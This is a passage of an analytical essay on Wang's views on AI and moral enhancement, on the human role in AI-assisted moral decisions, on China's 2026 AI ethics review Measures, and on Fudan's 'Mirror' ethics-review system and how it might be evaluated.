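Wang and her co-authors find that RLHF does not give a model character, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat the missing inner morality as something engineers can supply. Zhang and colleagues present their framework as a preliminary concept and have not tested it. Kasat's results suggest that models' explanations already sound like those of someone at the top level, so an engineer who judged progress by them might conclude at the outset that no work was needed. The order of the tiers is also doubtful, because Kohlberg thought that children pass through the stages in sequence, but a language model is trained on text about playground punishments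 and universal rights in the same run.

Even success would not remove the need for outside control, and the framework itself includes filters, risk ratings and expert feedback. In its constitution, Anthropic likewise tells Claude to give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, because Claude's values may be flawed. Wang and her co-authors are right to call for governance and law, but they don't need the argument about character to justify it. People of excellent character also live under laws, because they make mistakes and others cannot see their motives.

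### Technologies for better people

Moral enhancement is the use of technology to improve people's moral judgement, motivation or conduct. Wang described three routes to it in a lecture at a forum on 19 December 2025, summarised by the host, AI-HSS (2025). Biotechnology, including nanomedicine and gene editing, would act on the body to improve moral character, but critics object that it infringes free will. Virtual reality would strengthen moral agency through immersive experience, but it risks mind control, and its lessons may not carry over into real life. AI could help people make moral decisions, but it would take away some of their power to decide for themselves, and its algorithms are opaque.

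Wang returned to virtual reality in a 2026 paper with Zhou and Liu, which builds on work by Zahiu, Mihailov and Earp. Their 2023 paper, *Empathy training through virtual reality*, argued that a virtual experience can improve people without bypassing their capacity to reflect. A user sees the world from someone else's position and remains free to reject the lesson. Wang, Zhou and Liu agree that virtual reality is promising but think that more empathy is not enough, because moral situations often involve uncertainty and conflicting interests. A nurse with one free bed and two patients may feel deeply for both and still not know whom to admit. Wang, Zhou and Liu therefore recommend simulations of "problematic situations", a phrase Dewey also used for the kind of doubt that prompts inquiry, where a person has to work out what to do.

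The proposal improves on empathy training because it exercises judgement as well as feeling. It also gives the designer more power, because the designer decides what happens after the nurse chooses. If every broken rule ends in disaster, the nurse learns the designer's ethics as though it were a fact about hospitals. A good simulation would let different choices turn out well or badly, as they do in life, and have trainees discuss them afterwards. Only a comparison of how trained and untrained nurses later behave on the ward could show whether the lessons carry over.

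### Who makes the final decision?

In the lecture, Wang divided AI's possible roles in moral decisions into substitute decision-maker, adviser and Socratic partner. For example, a daughter might have to decide whether her father, who has dementia, should move into a care home. A substitute would choose for her. An adviser would recommend a choice and explain it. A Socratic partner would ask what her father used to say about such places, or whether her own exhaustion is affecting her view of his safety, and leave the decision to her.

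According to AI-HSS, Wang insisted that AI should help people make better decisions and must not replace or control them, and that people must keep the final decision. She also called for regulation of algorithms, for companies to meet their ethical responsibilities, and for value-sensitive design to resolve moral conflicts. Requiring people to keep the final decision rules out AI as a true substitute but permits it as an adviser. The requirement protects people who use an adviser less than it seems to, because the daughter could accept every recommendation without thinking and still formally make the final decision.

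That is a realistic danger. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Aharoni and colleagues (2024) in which 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who had written them. They rated GPT-4's evaluations above those written by people on almost every dimension, including trustworthiness, and the researchers warned that users might accept harmful guidance uncritically. The advice may often be good, but merely following it does not make a person a better moral judge, which was the aim of moral enhancement.

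A Socratic partner fits Wang's aim best. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports a similar view among scholars who want AI to encourage reflection, not act as a moral authority. Because the user still does the thinking, a Socratic partner also partly answers the worry in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* that technology might make moral improvement less of an achievement. But questions can steer people too. An AI that kept asking the daughter about her father's safety and never about his wishes would push her towards the care home without recommending it.

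Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, suggest an AI adviser trained on a person's own writings, which would make that person's changing values explicit. This would reduce the risk that a company's values displace the user's. It would also extend the mirror effect to private life, because a model trained on someone's past writings could present their old prejudices as self-knowledge.

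People who build AI to act on its own raise a different objection. Lazar argues that agents will face far too many choices for people to review each one without losing the benefits of using agents, so the systems themselves need moral competence. This is persuasive for small, reversible choices, such as how politely to word a reminder. A decision like the one about the care home is worth the daughter's time, because she and her father will have to live with it. Wang's principle can work if people set the limits in advance and decide the serious cases themselves, though they then need a way to tell which cases are serious. For those cases, a designer could ask users to write down their own view before they see the AI's. If they nearly always switched to the AI's view when the two differed, they would be doing little more than approving its decisions.

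## How does she want ethics review to work, and can AI help with it?

Wang's principle that people must keep the final decision also applies to her own work, because her team has helped build an AI system for ethics review. In China, an ethics committee normally makes the decision on a research project. Wang defended these committees in "Ethics committees promote responsible research in China", a two-page comment published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024.

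There is good general reason to believe that ethics committees promote responsible research, since their members can ask for changes early and don't need the project to succeed. But a committee can only examine what researchers submit. In 2019, Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui had forged the ethics approval for his gene-editing experiment. Committees therefore promote responsible research only if someone checks that the review took place and follows the project afterwards.

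### Three tiers of review

Ethics committees began in medicine and the life sciences and gradually spread to other fields, as Huang (2024), in *The History and Functions of Science and Technology Ethics Committees*, recounts. China has now made review mandatory for science and technology more broadly. Fudan University's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026) describes a system with three tiers:

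- **National.** The National Science and Technology Ethics Committee and its subcommittees coordinate the system.
- **Regional or professional.** Review centres help institutions to work together.
- **Institutional.** Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies run their own committees, which have the main responsibility for review.

Wang sits on the national subcommittee for medicine, and there are others for the life sciences and AI. Each has a heavy workload because it covers many fields, according to *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions in the field of biomedical research in China* (2023). That paper recommends specialist working groups at the national level, and regional committees that would train institutions' committees and regularly evaluate them. Regular evaluation is the more important proposal, since the members of an institution's committee review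 their own colleagues' work.

### The 2026 rules for AI

China's general rules on ethics review date from 2023. Their first article, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists "responsible innovation" among their aims. On 20 March 2026, ten government departments and national bodies added trial Measures for AI, which took effect the same day. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced them in early April. *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), a summary by the European standards project SESEC, lists CAST, which runs the Institute jointly with Fudan, among the ten.

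The Measures cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) provides an unofficial translation. Each organisation is responsible for reviewing its own projects through a committee with experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. An organisation without a competent committee must commission a review centre. The project leader submits a plan covering the algorithms, data sources, tests and intended users, with a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow the rules.

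The committee then considers six matters: human well-being, fairness, control and reliability, transparency, traceable responsibility, and privacy. The draft listed five, without well-being or privacy, according to a newspaper commentary that October by the Tongji University law scholar Zhu Yue (2025). Well-being is one of Wang's criteria for governance that is itself ethical, so the final list is closer to her standard, though nothing shows that she influenced the change.

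How much scrutiny a project receives depends on its risk and urgency.

| Procedure | When it applies | Who examines the project | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Most projects | At least five committee members, from all the required fields | 30 days |
| Simplified | Everyday levels of risk, minor changes, routine follow-up | At least two members; a doubt, disagreement or negative opinion sends the project to the general procedure | 30 days |
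| Emergency | Public emergencies | The committee, with outside advisers if necessary | 72 hours |
| Expert re-examination | High-risk projects that have passed the first review | A panel organised by the authorities, whose opinion guides the committee's decision | A further 30 days |

The three kinds of high-risk project are systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems that can sway public opinion or mobilise people; and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk.

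A committee may approve a project, reject it, or tell the team to revise it and return for another review. Geopolitechs translates the last option as "approval after modification", but the Chinese text requires a second review, so a team can't get approval just by promising to fix a problem. Committees must normally check approved projects at least every 12 months, or every six months for high-risk ones, and can suspend or end them.

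In 2022 Wang and her co-authors objected to AI providers monopolising ethical review, and these rules only partly meet that objection. A company's own committee still reviews its projects first, and an applicant who disagrees with the decision must appeal to the same committee. Expert re-examination brings in outsiders, but the authorities may waive it for generative AI and some other services if another approval or registration process already covers ethics. The ministry (2026) presents the waiver as a way to reduce the burden on companies. It also avoids duplicated work, but the public then depends on how rigorous the ethics review is in the other process.

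The Measures create no penalties of their own and rely on existing laws on data, cybersecurity and scientific research. Zhu contrasts them with the European Union's AI Act, which gives law priority over ethical principles and sets up no ethics review. The practical effect of the Measures is still uncertain. In May 2026 the ministry began a pilot programme in provinces that host national AI innovation zones, as Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported. The programme's tasks include setting up committees and review centres and turning experience into technical standards.

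### How Mirror works

More review means more work for committees, and Wang's Institute and its partners presented Mirror as a way to help. They launched version 1.0 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 and version 2.0 at the same event on 17 July 2026. The name comes from a line by the 12th-century philosopher Zhu Xi about a pond that opens like a mirror, and is unrelated to the "mirror effect" in the 2022 paper.

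Wang leads the ethics team. Jiang Yu-Gang and Ma Xingjun lead teams from Fudan's institute for trustworthy embodied intelligence, and Yang Yajun leads one from the School of Life Sciences. Zhongshan Hospital, affiliated with Fudan, helped calibrate the rules and test the system in clinical settings. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where Wang's co-authors on the 2022 paper worked, supported the first version.

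Fudan University's *AI-Empowered Technology Ethics Review* (2025) describes version 1.0 as a language model with four modules built around it. The model has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and is fine-tuned on data from ethics reviews. A rule updater regularly collects new policies and regulations from the web. A graph builder organises them into a network by level and field. A rule matcher finds the rules that apply to a project, and a rule reviewer checks the project against them.

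A researcher or committee member gives Mirror a project document, which the software divides into passages. For each passage, it retrieves relevant rules and gives them to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This lets the model use the current text of a rule instead of relying on what it learned in training. The model assesses whether the passage complies, assigns a risk level and explains its assessment with references to the source text. Mirror then combines the results in a draft report for the committee.

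Version 2.0 adds what Fudan calls reinforcement learning from expert feedback. The name suggests a form of RLHF in which ethics review specialists replace ordinary raters. Fudan says this aligns the system with experts' priorities, criteria and professional language. The new version can also check whether an application is complete and answer questions during the review. Institutions can add their own rules and run the system on their own computers, which keeps patients' data and unpublished research in-house.

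### A medical proposal, step by step

Suppose a Shanghai hospital wants to develop a model that checks eye photographs for damage from diabetes. Clinics in a rural county would use it, and patients would go home without seeing a doctor if it found no damage. The team plans to train the model on 50,000 photographs of the hospital's own patients, who agreed to let their records be used for treatment and teaching.

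Mirror's completeness check might first flag that the application lacks an emergency plan. Mirror would then compare passages of the proposal with the rules.

| Passage | Matching rule in the Measures | Possible flag |
|---|---|---|
| Patients agreed to treatment and teaching | Private data need adequate protection | High risk: the consent may not cover training an AI model |
| All the photographs come from one city hospital | Data selection must be reasonable and guard against bias | Medium risk: the model may work less well for rural patients |
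| Patients with clear results see no doctor | Users must be able to intervene; highly autonomous health systems need expert re-examination | High risk: add a doctor's check and prepare for a second review |

The draft report might recommend that the team revise and resubmit the proposal. That would save the committee time and give the researchers something specific to correct.

But the third flag raises a question that no rule settles. Suppose 10,000 people in the county have diabetes, and 500 of them have the eye disease. Visiting specialists can examine only 2,000 people, and would find 95 of the 100 cases in that group. The model could screen everyone and find 450 cases. It would also miss 50, compared with five for the specialists, and some of those 50 people might ignore their symptoms after being told their eyes were healthy. If the committee insists that a doctor examine every patient,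 400 people with the disease could go unscreened. The committee has to decide whether finding far more disease justifies falsely reassuring more people, and it should hear from patients in the county first.

Wang was the corresponding author of a 2025 paper with Qu and Chen whose title is a question about how large medical models can achieve patient-centred care. The Measures allow for that question but don't include it explicitly. Their test of control, for example, is whether users can guide and override a system. In a clinic, the user is usually a doctor or nurse, and the system is used on the patient. Rules on informed consent protect research participants, but a patient who encounters the finished product at a clinic isn't a research participant.

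Other Chinese researchers raise issues that a reviewer could add. In *医疗领域大模型伦理风险识别、治理及前瞻研究*, a study of the ethical risks of large medical models, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat relations among doctors, patients and AI as a separate risk, alongside privacy, algorithmic decisions and social fairness. Lü and Du (2026), who study paternalism in medical AI, want patients to take a meaningful part in decisions while doctors keep a moderate authority to make up for the machines' limitations. For the eye model, a reviewer should therefore ask whether patients will know that software read their photographs, whether they can ask for a doctor instead, and who will explain an uncertain result. Mirror starts from written rules, so it may miss these questions unless the committee adds them to its own rules.

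### What is in use

Fudan's launch announcement says that version 2.0 covers six fields: life sciences, biomedicine, medical devices, organ transplantation, ethics review for journal publications, and medical AI. But it says the team has calibrated the rules only for medical AI and for basic research, which was the focus of version 1.0 and isn't one of the six. For the other five fields, the team is still collecting knowledge and refining rules.

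The announcement likewise describes the system both as "put into operation" and as undergoing "pilot applications". Both descriptions refer to Fudan and a national pilot base for medical AI led by Zhongshan Hospital. Read cautiously, this means that two connected institutions are trying the system out.

In 2025 Fudan said that Mirror's model was more accurate and professional in ethics review than leading Chinese open models and advanced foreign closed ones, but gave no figures. The 2026 announcement doesn't include accuracy or error rates either, and no independent evaluation appears to have been published. The claim about version 1.0 is plausible, since a small model tuned for a narrow task can beat a larger general one. But the comparison is out of date, because general models have improved greatly since July 2025.

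### Will the committee still decide?

The developers say that Mirror assists ethics committees and does not replace them. This answers the objection that a machine should not approve research, but reviewers could still come to defer to Mirror. Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, one of the experts Wang Meihua interviewed in July 2026, warned that people are growing used to leaving judgement to machines and may lose the habit of thinking critically. Wei was speaking of AI in general, but a committee with many applications to review and a well-written draft report for each is clearly at risk of this.

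The number of problems that go unnoticed depends heavily on how members use Mirror's report. Suppose Mirror misses 10% of serious problems, and a committee working alone misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, only 2% of problems escape both. If members consider only what Mirror has flagged, at least 10% escape. A busy institution might accept 10%, since the committee alone misses 20%, but that is five times as many as two separate readings would miss. One remedy is to have at least two members read each application without Mirror's report, then compare their findings with it. This would reduce the time saved, but it would also show the institution what Mirror tends to miss.

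Calling a system an assistant does not ensure that people supervise it. Liang Zheng, another of Wang Meihua's interviewees, gave the example of some carmakers that advertised driver assistance in a way that led customers to think they could take their hands off the wheel, then blamed them after an accident for not reading the manual. Liang wants developers and providers to share responsibility with users. The Measures encourage the use of new technology in ethics review, but they do not specify how committees may use it or who is liable when it fails to detect a danger.

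The developers' other main reply is that reviewers can trace Mirror's reasons to particular rules and passages. This is more useful than a score alone, because reviewers can quickly see when a flag rests on a misreading. It helps much less with omissions, which are the errors most likely to hurt someone, because there is no reference to check for a risk that Mirror has overlooked.

If past reviewers paid close attention to consent forms but little to whether rural patients would benefit, a model trained on their feedback will probably do the same. This is the mirror effect again, except that the model reproduces experts' habits instead of the web's prejudices. The rule updater can add a new regulation, but it cannot correct the model where experienced reviewers have been wrong. Developers could reduce the problem by recording disagreements among experts instead of training towards a single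 preferred answer, and by also getting feedback from patients and researchers in other fields.

Some critics may also fear that checking for compliance will crowd out deliberation. Mirror could instead give members more time to argue about the eye clinic by finding the missing forms for them, but only if institutions use the time that way. A hospital that uses Mirror to put twice as many applications through each meeting will get faster compliance checks and no more deliberation. Of Wang's three levels, Mirror helps with ethics as an instrument of governance, while people still have to ask whether the rules themselves are justified.

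The choice of pilot sites makes outside testing especially important. The national base, where construction began in July 2025, both develops and tests medical AI. By March 2026 it had released six medical foundation models and nine applications, according to Xinmin Evening News (2026). Zhongshan Hospital leads the base and also helped calibrate the rules that Mirror applies to medical AI. An organisation that produces medical AI has therefore helped set the standard for reviewing it, although clinical experts are the right people to consult.

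A convincing evaluation would come from people with no stake in Mirror or the base. They could give old and new proposals, some with serious flaws planted, to committees working with and without Mirror. They should report how many flaws each group missed, how many false alarms Mirror raised, and whether members changed correct judgements after reading its report. Running Mirror on private computers protects confidential data but makes such a study harder, so the developers would need to give the evaluators a copy to test.
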